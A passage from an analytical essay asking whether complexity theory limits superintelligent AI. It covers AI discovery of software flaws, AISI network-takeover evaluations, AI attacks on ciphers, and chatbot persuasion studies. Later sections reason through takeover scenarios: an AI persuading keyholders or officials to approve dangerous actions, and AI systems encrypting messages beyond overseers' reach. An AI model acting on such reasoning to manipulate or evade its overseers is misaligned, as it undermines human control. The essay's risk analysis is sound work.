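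False reports create more work for defenders than for attackers. An attacker can test a suspected flaw and discard it if nothing happens, but curl's maintainers have to investigate each report, because ignoring a real vulnerability could put billions of installations at risk. By July 2026 the maintainers were so overloaded that they stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month.

### From one flaw to a whole network

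Breaking into an organisation usually takes a chain of steps, such as getting into one machine, stealing passwords and moving on to others. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network to test AI models on such chains. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

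AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also took over a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. As with the 100-step plan in the previous section, a small gain in reliability at each step would be enough to explain it. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and a single failure ended the attempt, the failure rate per step would only have to fall from 3.7% to 1.6%. In real attempts, a model can often retry a failed step.

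The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that more computing also helps, and that newer models complete more of the attack than older ones with the same amount of computing. So newer models seem to get better results from the same computing in network attacks as well as in finding flaws.

The simulation was easier than many real networks. It had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI also designed it to be solvable, so there was a route to full control, whereas a real attacker can't be sure one exists. Still, none of the steps required a general solution to an undecidable problem, and human hackers' attacks don't require one either.

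### Do the flaws run out?

A better objection to the danger is that software has a limited number of flaws, and defenders can use AI to find them first. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Mozilla statement that it fixed 22 security flaws Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and then 271 more that Mythos Preview found. *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* (The Next Web) reports that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argues that the flaws are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla added that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen so far. If so, the model's advantage is speed and volume, and there may be no large reserve of flaws that only a superhuman mind could find, although nobody can know this until such a mind has looked.

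Spring takes the opposite view, arguing from Rice's theorem that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is practically unlimited. He recommends concentrating on fast repairs and on systems that can withstand attacks. The theorem doesn't establish that the supply is practically unlimited, because any program's text is finite and a finite number of corrections would remove all of its coding errors.

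Spring's conclusion is more convincing for software that keeps changing. Stenberg points out that new features and some fixes introduce new flaws. Suppose developers add two flaws a month and their tools find 10% of the existing flaws each month. The total will settle at 20, because the tools will then find two a month, and the average flaw will survive about ten months. If better tools find 50% a month, the total falls to four and the average lifetime to two months, but neither reaches zero. Some real flaws are much harder to find than others, and those would survive much longer than average.

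Stenberg proposes using the age of newly discovered flaws to test whether the tools have found nearly all of them. If they had, they would be turning up only recent mistakes. In April 2026, the average and median age of the vulnerabilities found in curl had not begun to fall. He cautions that the data come from a single project.

Later figures don't suggest that curl is running out of vulnerabilities either. The releases of April, June and September 2026 fixed 8, 18 and 9 vulnerabilities, and the release planned for 14 October will fix 22, one of them rated high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*). The low figure for September followed the month in which the team accepted no reports. Together the four releases fix 57 vulnerabilities, more than the roughly 50 Stenberg had predicted for the whole year. Part of the increase probably comes from more people searching with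 better tools, so the number of fixes can rise even while the number of remaining flaws falls.

Defenders don't need to find every flaw if attackers can find only the same ones. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the defender has an independent 95% chance of finding and fixing each one. An attacker whose tool always finds the same flaws as the defender's would find none of those that remain. But if the attacker's tool has an independent 10% chance of finding each remaining flaw, the chance of finding at least one is about 39%. Raising the defender's success rate to 99% reduces this to about 10%.

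It therefore matters whether attackers or defenders get each new model first. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to large technology companies and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. On 6 October 2026 it expanded a programme that gives approved security professionals access to its strongest models with fewer restrictions. Defenders have also worked on automating repairs. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, teams competed to build systems that find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help.

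Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as happened with fuzzing. Developers can search their code for vulnerabilities before releasing it, while attackers have no access to it. But the researchers warn that the transition could be turbulent, and a superintelligence that nobody controls would disrupt the arrangement in which defenders get the best model first.

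Finding a flaw also protects nobody until developers have written a fix and users have installed it. Stenberg describes a large American power infrastructure company that found an outdated copy of curl's code on its computers and asked his team to update it. The copy had several publicly known vulnerabilities, but it had come with another application, and only that application's maker could safely replace it. An attacker might have been able to break into the company using a flaw that was already public.

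## Do encryption and other deliberately hard problems keep a superintelligence out?

Attackers often find an easy way into ordinary software because nobody designs it to be hard to break. A cipher's designers, however, choose the problem the attacker has to solve, and they can make it as large as they like. Adams wants barriers of this kind around AI and thinks hard problems could be used to build "boxes that no intelligence can escape", although he admits that he has no exact way of turning cryptography into AI safety. He doesn't describe such a box, but encryption is the closest existing thing to one.

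### What a sound cipher guarantees

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used cipher in which sender and receiver share one secret key. Its shortest key is 128 random bits, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A machine that tried a billion trillion keys a second would need about ten billion years to try them all, so even a superintelligence would need a shortcut.

Cryptographers call a cipher secure if no feasible attack does noticeably better than guessing, even when the attacker can get messages of its choice encrypted. Proving this for even one cipher whose key is shorter than the messages it protects would also prove that P ≠ NP. Nobody has done that, so confidence in AES rests on decades of failed attacks.

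Adams moves straight from NP-complete problems to ciphers, but a cipher built on an NP-hard problem can be weak. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based one on a simple version of the bag-packing problem, which is one of Adams's examples. An eavesdropper had to work out which numbers from a public list added up to a given total, which is NP-hard in general. But the recipient had to be able to read the message, so each list disguised an easy case of the problem. In 1982 Adi Shamir found an efficient way to undo the disguise, which broke the cipher without making the general problem any easier.

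A cipher needs a problem that is hard for nearly every key its users might generate. Strong limits include hardness on average, so they imply that secure ciphers exist, but they don't establish that AES is one of them.

### Factoring and lattices

RSA, which protects much of online banking, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take today's computers many trillions of years, according to Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. A large quantum computer could break RSA by factoring efficiently, and it could also break the elliptic-curve systems that many websites use. Nobody has built a large enough machine, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when one exists.

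Quantum computers threaten AES much less. The general quantum search described earlier would reduce the steps needed to find a 128-bit key from 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁶⁴, and using a 256-bit key raises the number back to about 2¹²⁸.

Post-quantum systems replace factoring with problems that have no known efficient quantum solution. Many use lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In a typical lattice problem, the attacker sees a long list of linear equations and has to recover the secret numbers in them. School algebra would solve the equations if they were exact, but the system adds a small random error to each. The American standards body NIST has adopted two lattice-based systems, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM already protects about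 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, usually alongside an older method.

### AI as a codebreaker

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes Mythos Preview's attacks on the mathematics behind cryptographic systems. Its main target was HAWK, a lattice-based signature system that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for standardisation. The model took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find and exploit a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. This cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key for a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, or from almost 600 years to about five minutes at a billion steps a second.

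The attack still takes exponential time, so HAWK's designers could restore its security by doubling the key size, but HAWK would then lose much of its appeal. They withdrew it from the competition, according to the security company Keyfactor.

The model also attacked weakened ciphers, which researchers study to learn how much safety margin the full versions have. One was AES with 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling, where the model made the best attack of its kind 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker would still need the defender to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs, which would take about 10¹⁵ years at a billion inputs a second.

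A preliminary result on LEA, a cipher for small devices, better illustrates what a new method can do. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds would take 2⁸⁶ steps, or more than two billion years at the same speed. Anthropic reports that the model's attack takes less than an hour on a desktop computer, though it doesn't work on the full cipher.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by an internal model, on the kind of lattices that the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards use. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it eventually grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. This speedup doesn't hold at practical sizes, where it would be a disaster for the standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of 21 cryptographers, describes the attack's scale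 as "galactic". Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, much more than the best earlier attacks.

The attack gains its advantage as the lattice's building blocks get larger. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the blocks at a fixed size and add more of them for extra security, as IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* explains. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but considers it an open question whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break real systems.

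Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without this regular structure, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. Ciphers built on these lattices are slower, so resisting a better codebreaker may require giving up some efficiency.

IT-Administrator mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers, which build on OpenAI's reported refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis. If that refutation is correct, the strong limits granted to the critics include a false conjecture. P ≠ NP could still be true and secure ciphers could still exist, because a running time can grow more slowly than every cⁿ with c > 1 and still be impractically long at the sizes that ciphers use.

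Other discoveries may be closer to practice. On 2 December, American security agencies said AI companies had disclosed findings that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies added that the findings posed no immediate and widespread threat.

Defenders can prepare for the failure of a cipher without knowing which one will fail. CIRG recommends combining two ciphers that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If a superintelligence had an independent 10% chance of breaking each, it would have a 1% chance of reading the message. The panel also wants systems in which engineers can replace a broken cipher quickly, though this doesn't protect messages an attacker has already copied.

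### Ways round the mathematics

Intelligence agencies have broken into encrypted systems for decades without solving the mathematical problems underlying the encryption. *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses Edward Snowden's leaks to describe how US National Security Agency agents intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them, obtained keys by hacking or through legal orders, and tapped the private cables between Google's data centres. The essay concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often "among the least of the factors" in a system's security.

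Sometimes the flaw is in the program that carries out the encryption. Heartbleed, a bug in a popular encryption library that became public in 2014, let strangers read parts of a server's memory, which could include its private keys, even though the cipher was working as designed.

AI now finds flaws like this too. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found errors in several of the most popular cryptographic libraries. Some of these errors would let an attacker decrypt messages or forge certificates, the files browsers use to verify a website's identity. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, one forgery flaw was in wolfSSL, a library used in billions of devices. wolfSSL's developers have since fixed it. With a forged certificate, an attacker can pose as a bank, and the customer's browser will encrypt the password correctly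 but send it to the attacker.

Even perfect encryption software leaves the data exposed at both ends. A doctor has to decrypt a medical record to use it, and an intruder on the doctor's computer can read it then. An attacker can also trick the doctor into handing it over. An AI that manages a company's email needs no attack, because the company has already given it access. A cipher can therefore meet three of the four conditions set out earlier, by being large, unfavourable and immune to approximation, and still fail to block a harm that doesn't require breaking it.

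### Guessing a password from a conversation

Suppose an employee of an AI company sets the password that keeps a new model off the internet, then chats with the model for a week. Could a superintelligence guess the password on the first attempt, using only the conversation?

There are 62⁸, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, possible eight-character passwords made of digits and upper- and lowercase letters. If the employee generated one at random, the conversation contains no clue to it, and the model's chance of guessing it on one try is about one in 2 × 10¹⁴, however well it reasons. This limit doesn't depend on complexity theory and would hold even if P = NP, because the model lacks information rather than computing time.

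If the employee made the password up, some guesses are much better than others. The model can infer the employee's native language, age and education, and favour passwords that such people tend to choose. But even if each fact rules out half the remaining possibilities, it takes about 48 facts to single out one password from 2 × 10¹⁴. Further clues also get harder to interpret. An irritable reply might reflect the employee's character, or just a bad night's sleep. If the password is the name of the employee's first cat, and a previous owner named the cat, a week of conversation about other things will reveal almost nothing about it.

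But real attackers rarely have to solve such a hard problem. Many people choose common passwords, and an attacker can try those passwords on many accounts. If one employee in a thousand uses the most popular password, a single guess at each of a thousand accounts has a 63% chance of opening at least one. The model could also ask employees for details that people often use in passwords, such as a pet's name.

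The password protection itself may also be weak. Short passwords are safe only while the system limits the number of guesses. An attacker who steals the file of scrambled passwords can test guesses on its own machines, and at a billion guesses a second it would try all 2 × 10¹⁴ possible passwords in two and a half days.

### Proving that code is correct

Defenders can rule out whole classes of flaws with formal verification. A programmer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do, and then proves mathematically that the code does it. Finding the proof can take years, but a small, simple program can check each step quickly.

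The defender can write the program with the proof in mind, so this time the defender gets to choose an easy instance. If the proof is right, the program has no flaw of the kind it rules out for a superintelligence to find, and this doesn't depend on any hardness conjecture.

The best-known verified system is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished proving that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code matched their specification. Later proofs showed that the kernel stops programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. The proofs assume that the hardware works as described and that some start-up and low-level code is correct. They don't rule out timing leaks, where one program learns something from how long another takes, and they don't cover the programs that run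 on the kernel.

The original proof took about 20 person-years. wolfSSL has around two million lines of code, so verifying it at the same rate would take more than 4,000 person-years. AI could reduce this work, since nobody has to trust the author of a proof that a machine can check. Anthropic published its lattice results with proofs in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked mathematics. Its AES attack had no such proof when the company announced it, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that an idea the model had found in a week was correct. The lattice proofs are only indirect evidence that AI could verify large programs, which is a different kind of work.

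A proof checker can't check whether the specification is what people wanted. Lean confirms that Anthropic's lattice proofs prove their formal statements, but Martin reports that only AI models had compared those statements with the papers.

The same gap causes problems in software. Symbolic Software (2026) reported sixteen bugs in libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified cryptography. Some were in the verified specifications and others in the surrounding code. One function rejected 75% of valid signatures, and one program never checked certificates. Verification limits the search for mistakes to the specification and the unverified code, which leaves much less to check if the defender has planned the system well.

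### What stays locked

Under strong limits, a superintelligence that steals an encrypted backup cannot read it if the cipher is sound and the key is random and stored where the AI cannot reach it. The same is true of recorded messages encrypted with a sound post-quantum system. Messages protected only by RSA stay secret until someone builds a large quantum computer.

Digital signatures come closer to the barriers Adams has in mind. If a machine obeys only commands signed with a key kept in a vault, the AI cannot forge a command. But it might still persuade the keyholder to sign one, or tamper with the part of the machine that checks signatures. A boxed AI is also useful only if its answers get out, and people will act on those answers even though encryption does not make them safe.

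Encryption doesn't prevent data from being destroyed. An intruder that cannot read a hospital's records may still be able to erase them. It may also be able to encrypt them again with its own key, leaving the hospital with an intractable decryption problem. If AI systems encrypted their messages to one another, strong limits would also prevent human overseers from reading them.

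## Does influencing people require predicting them?

Locks and signatures still depend on the people who hold the keys, and an AI might persuade one of them to use a key on its behalf. A critic of AI risk can reply that a human being is far harder to compute than a cipher, so an AI could never work out what to say. This reply is sound if influencing people requires predicting exactly what they will do, but much weaker if it only requires methods that work on enough people, enough of the time.

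### Why nobody can predict a person exactly

A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons. Suppose, as a drastic simplification, that each one is either on or off. Suppose also that an AI has a template that matches a particular brain in all but 1% of its neurons. The remaining billion neurons could be in any of 2^1,000,000,000 combinations, a number with about 300 million digits, which is too many for any computer to check one by one.

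The AI would also need to know what the person has recently seen and heard, such as an argument with a boss. It would lack that information even if P = NP, just as it would lack the information to guess a password from a week of conversation.

Still, having many possible brain states doesn't by itself make a person unpredictable. The air in a room has vastly more possible arrangements of molecules than a brain has states, but physicists can predict its pressure very accurately because pressure depends only on averages. The difficulty of predicting a person depends mainly on how much their behaviour is affected by details that nobody can observe.

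Major events in people's lives seem to be hard to predict. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for families in a study that follows children from birth. The teams had rich data and modern machine learning, but the best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. One outcome was eviction, which happened to 6% of the families in the training data, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*. Someone who predicted that no family would be evicted would therefore have been right for 94% of those families without knowing anything about them.

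Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from a decades-long study to find out why predictions of life outcomes fail (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). They think the causes they found may apply broadly.

Some things about people are easier to predict. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models reading people's essays predicted cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. The people in the sample were all Britons born in 1958, so the result may not hold for other groups. Ability is fairly stable, whereas an eviction depends partly on landlords, employers and luck. A superintelligence might find patterns that all 160 teams missed, but it could not recover events that the data don't reflect.

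### Averages are cheap to measure

Suppose one message persuades 5% of the people who receive it, and a reworded version persuades 6%. A sender who tests each version on about 8,000 randomly chosen people has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. The sender doesn't need to know which recipients will respond, or why.

The number of people such a test needs grows with the square of the precision required, however complicated those people are. Measuring an average ten times as precisely takes about a hundred times as many people. The test avoids the exponential growth that rules out searching through brain states, because the sender never searches through them.

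The sender also has some idea of what to try first, since people make predictable mistakes. A cognitive bias is a mental shortcut that tends to cause systematic errors in judgement. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* quotes the whistleblower Christopher Wylie, who compares exploiting these biases to hacking, where the attacker also looks for a weak point in a system. The comparison is a good one because an attacker needs only some of the weak points, and can reuse one that works on most people with little extra effort.

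### Training a machine to steer choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes programs that found such weak points automatically. In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, a program called the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make players prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't make the target pay more often.

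Training the adversary on people would have taken far too long, so the researchers trained a small neural network to imitate people, using records of 484 players who had faced no adversary. The adversary practised against this network and then played against 157 new people, who chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest.

In simulations against the imitation, the adversary first rewarded the target repeatedly. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it. The player rarely saw those rewards, so the other square seemed worse than it was.

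Prediction played a part in this. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm achieved only 58% when tested on the imitation of people. But the prediction was crude. The researchers considered imitation networks with three to ten units, far from a simulation of 100 billion neurons, and the network only had to give useful odds on the player's next choice.

In a second game, the adversary received no information about how the player was responding. Players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. When the adversary chose the order of 350 shapes, players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

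In the third game, which involved trust, a human investor received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could pass any share of it to a trustee. The experimenter tripled that share, and the trustee chose how much to return. An adversary playing the trustee, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once it had won the investor's trust, and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them.

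In all three games the adversary controlled what the players saw, and the players had only cents at stake. *AI's influence on human decision making* (2021), a news release from CSIRO, the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, quotes him calling the research theoretical, although he also thought its implications could be staggering. In ordinary life, people have far more options than a choice between two squares, and no single program controls everything they see. An AI assistant that filters someone's messages and news would come closer to that control than most persuaders can.

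### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Conversation is a more realistic setting. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 British adults talk with one of 19 language models. The model was instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100. Averaged across the conditions tested, ratings after the conversation were 9.4 points higher than those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

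The researchers assigned the models one of eight strategies at random. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models given only a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from psychology did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents the argument in terms of the listener's moral values.

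The team also trained a reward model, a program that estimates how persuasive a reply will be, on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they had measured the change in opinion. The chatbot then generated at least a dozen possible replies at every turn, and the reward model picked one. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of the two open-source models they tested. It made the smaller one at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model. The gain for the leading commercial models was well under one point.

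Knowing about the individual helped surprisingly little. In the simplest test of personalisation, the model received the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. In other tests, the researchers trained models or reward models on this information and nine facts about the participant, such as age, gender and political party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

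Kellogg Insight's *Is AI mastering the art of persuasion* summarises other research more favourably, reporting that individualised messages generally do better than generic ones. That is compatible with the 0.43-point result, which is still an improvement. The article also notes that conversations with chatbots could become a new source of personal data. A model with years of someone's private messages would have much more information about them than one with a short questionnaire, and the British experiments don't show how much that would help.

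Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, a diminishing return similar to what fuzzers get from extra machines. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. On the same trend, matching that difference through computing alone would take more than a hundred times as much of it. Better methods can therefore produce gains that would otherwise require far more computing, as they did in the search for software flaws.

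Changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to explain the persuasiveness, because in a separate test, telling a model to invent information made it less accurate without making it significantly more persuasive.

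### Debate champions and canvassers

A chatbot could be persuasive and still be worse than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing the two, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants in the first three discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

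The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers, hired from a British fundraising firm, had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

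| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen survey workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily have been chance. In the first two experiments, no individual persuader's estimated effect reached the AI's average.

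The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to message lengths and delays similar to the debaters'. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds, whereas the AI had written almost 300 words in less than a second. With these limits in place, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made only about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims was strongly correlated with the size of the effect, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

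The AI won mainly by supplying more material than a person could type, not by computing what each participant was thinking. Strong complexity limits would not prevent an AI from doing this. But the result gives little reason to expect unlimited gains from greater intelligence. At human speed the AI was only as good as the best people, and participants can read only so much. According to some theories of communication, there are also firm psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025). Nobody knows how much more persuasive than people a superintelligence could be, just as nobody knew how much better than people go programs could be before they overtook the champions.

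### Persuading people against their own interest

People can change their opinion about a policy without losing anything. Persuading them to act against their own interest is harder, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect that AI will not do much better at it than trained humans. Their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet and argues against treating it as a separate species.

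The first three experiments of 2026 don't test this. AI changed opinions more than trained humans did, but participants gave up nothing by agreeing. The fourth comes closer. Participants talked about the charity Save the Children with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

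Donors gave up real money, so the result counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor. But the most anyone could lose was a pound they had just received, and giving to help children isn't against the interests of someone who wants to help them. The canvassers also had to type every answer during the conversation, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. A fundraising team could prepare replies in advance, which would reduce the difference in speed.

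A scam would be a better test, since the victim loses by complying. Hackenburg and colleagues mention scams among the dangers of persuasive AI but did not test one. They also cite evidence that effects on opinions can be unrelated to effects on actions, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to take political action. The prediction therefore remains open. Even if it is right, AI would match trained humans, who already persuade people to hand over their savings. An AI no better than a competent fraudster could still hold a very large number of conversations at once.

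A fraudster who succeeds with one person in a thousand and holds 20 conversations a day would succeed about once every 50 days. An AI with the same success rate and a million conversations a day would succeed about a thousand times a day, if it could reach that many people and nobody shut it down.

### Fading, attention and opposition

Persuasion wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, mostly about ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus after four and a half months, neither kind of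 conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

An AI could repeat the conversation, though nobody knows whether the effects would build up. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 13 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. Right after each conversation, the total would approach

13 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 22 points,

and it would fall to about 9 before the next. In reality, people might get bored, or there might be less room for each new conversation to change their minds.

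The fading of persuasive effects also matters less when one action is enough, such as donating money or handing over a password, because a later change of mind doesn't undo the action. Fading is a larger obstacle to a plan that needs people to hold a new belief for years.

The experiments probably overstate how much people would listen in ordinary life. Researchers paid the participants, and the political conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes. Most people would not answer a stranger who wanted to discuss housing policy for that long. Suppose 2% of an electorate of ten million had such a conversation, and 5% of those people switched their vote from one candidate to the other. Those 10,000 voters would change the gap between the candidates by 20,000 votes, or 0.2% of the total, which would decide only a very close election.

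An AI that people already use has less trouble reaching them. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. So far, labelling messages as AI-written has not made them less persuasive.

However, each conversation in these experiments had a single persuader arguing for one side. In a public dispute, both sides could use AI, and two equally good advocates might largely cancel each other out. The companies that build the models could then have the advantage, because they can decide which positions the models will argue for. If one model with aims of its own advised both sides, neither would have an independent advocate. People may also be more willing to listen to a friend or doctor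 they trust. The experiments used only strangers as persuaders, so they didn't test whether an AI would persuade people better than someone they already know.

None of these obstacles comes from computational hardness. They make the effect smaller, but a small effect can be enough to decide a close contest. The claim that AI could influence many people slightly therefore holds even if complexity theory places strong limits on intelligence.

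### Steering one particular person

The situation is different when a plan depends on one particular person doing what it requires at the right time. Among participants in the first two 2026 experiments who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with different groups of human persuaders. This is a large advantage, but the AI still failed to persuade about half of the policy's initial opponents, even though they gave up nothing by agreeing.

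Suppose an AI has a 48% chance of persuading any one official, and that the chances are independent. If its plan needs only one of five officials, it has about a 96% chance of persuading at least one. If the plan needs all five, the chance is about 2.5%. An ambitious AI would therefore look for plans that need only one official, and a careful organisation would require several people to approve anything dangerous. Requiring several approvals gives less protection if the same argument works on everyone, because the chances are then no longer independent.

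Experiments also help less with a single target such as the official, since it took thousands of people to tell a 5% response rate from a 6% one. If an argument fails, the persuader can't start over with the official, who may now be suspicious and warn colleagues. Practising on similar people would help, as practising on the imitation helped Dezfouli's adversary, but only to the extent that the official resembles them.

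Even under strong limits on intelligence, an AI can partly make up for poor prediction by watching how people respond and adjusting. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting when someone will open a window. Similarly, an AI that talks with an official every day could notice that flattery has failed and try something else. The limits also don't rule out offering money, making threats or impersonating the official's boss instead of using persuasion.

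But adjusting to people's reactions takes time and contact with them, and it works only while mistakes are recoverable. An AI that reveals its intentions to the wrong person may not get a second chance. The weakest takeover stories are therefore those in which a superintelligence works out in advance a long chain of exact reactions from particular people, each depending on the one before. Even if it could predict each reaction with 95% accuracy, far better than anything in these experiments, a chain of 50 would go as planned only about 8% of the time.

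## How much science can be done without solving intractable problems?

An AI could also gain power by making scientific discoveries, and critics expect hard problems to hinder that too. In a post quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam points out that chemistry is still hard to compute, even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s. He also lists some forms of protein folding among the exponentially difficult problems. Yet a program has since predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, which shows that a science can advance even though its central problem is NP-hard.

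### Hard in theory, quick in the cell

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so biologists want to predict it from the order of the amino acids. Suppose each of the 100 links in a short chain could take only three positions. The chain would then have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes, and trying them all at ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁷ years. Yet many proteins fold in less than a second. The biologist Cyrus Levinthal drew attention to this contrast in 1969.

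In the 1990s, several teams proved that simplified versions of the protein-folding problem are NP-hard. One popular version has only two kinds of amino acid, one that avoids water and one that doesn't. The chain lies on a grid, with one amino acid at each point it visits. The best fold puts the most pairs of water-avoiding amino acids side by side, not counting neighbours in the chain. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard. They constructed sequences whose best folds encode the answers to a packing problem, so a fast method for finding every sequence's best fold would also solve the packing problem quickly.

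Proteins fold through the random jostling of molecules, so a protein whose sequence was a hard instance would probably get stuck in a wrong shape, like the soap film in Aaronson's experiment. A cell can't rely on a protein that does this, so natural selection has favoured sequences that fold quickly and reliably, sometimes with the help of other proteins. Even so, some evolved proteins misfold and cause disease, including the prions behind mad cow disease.

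### What AlphaFold learned

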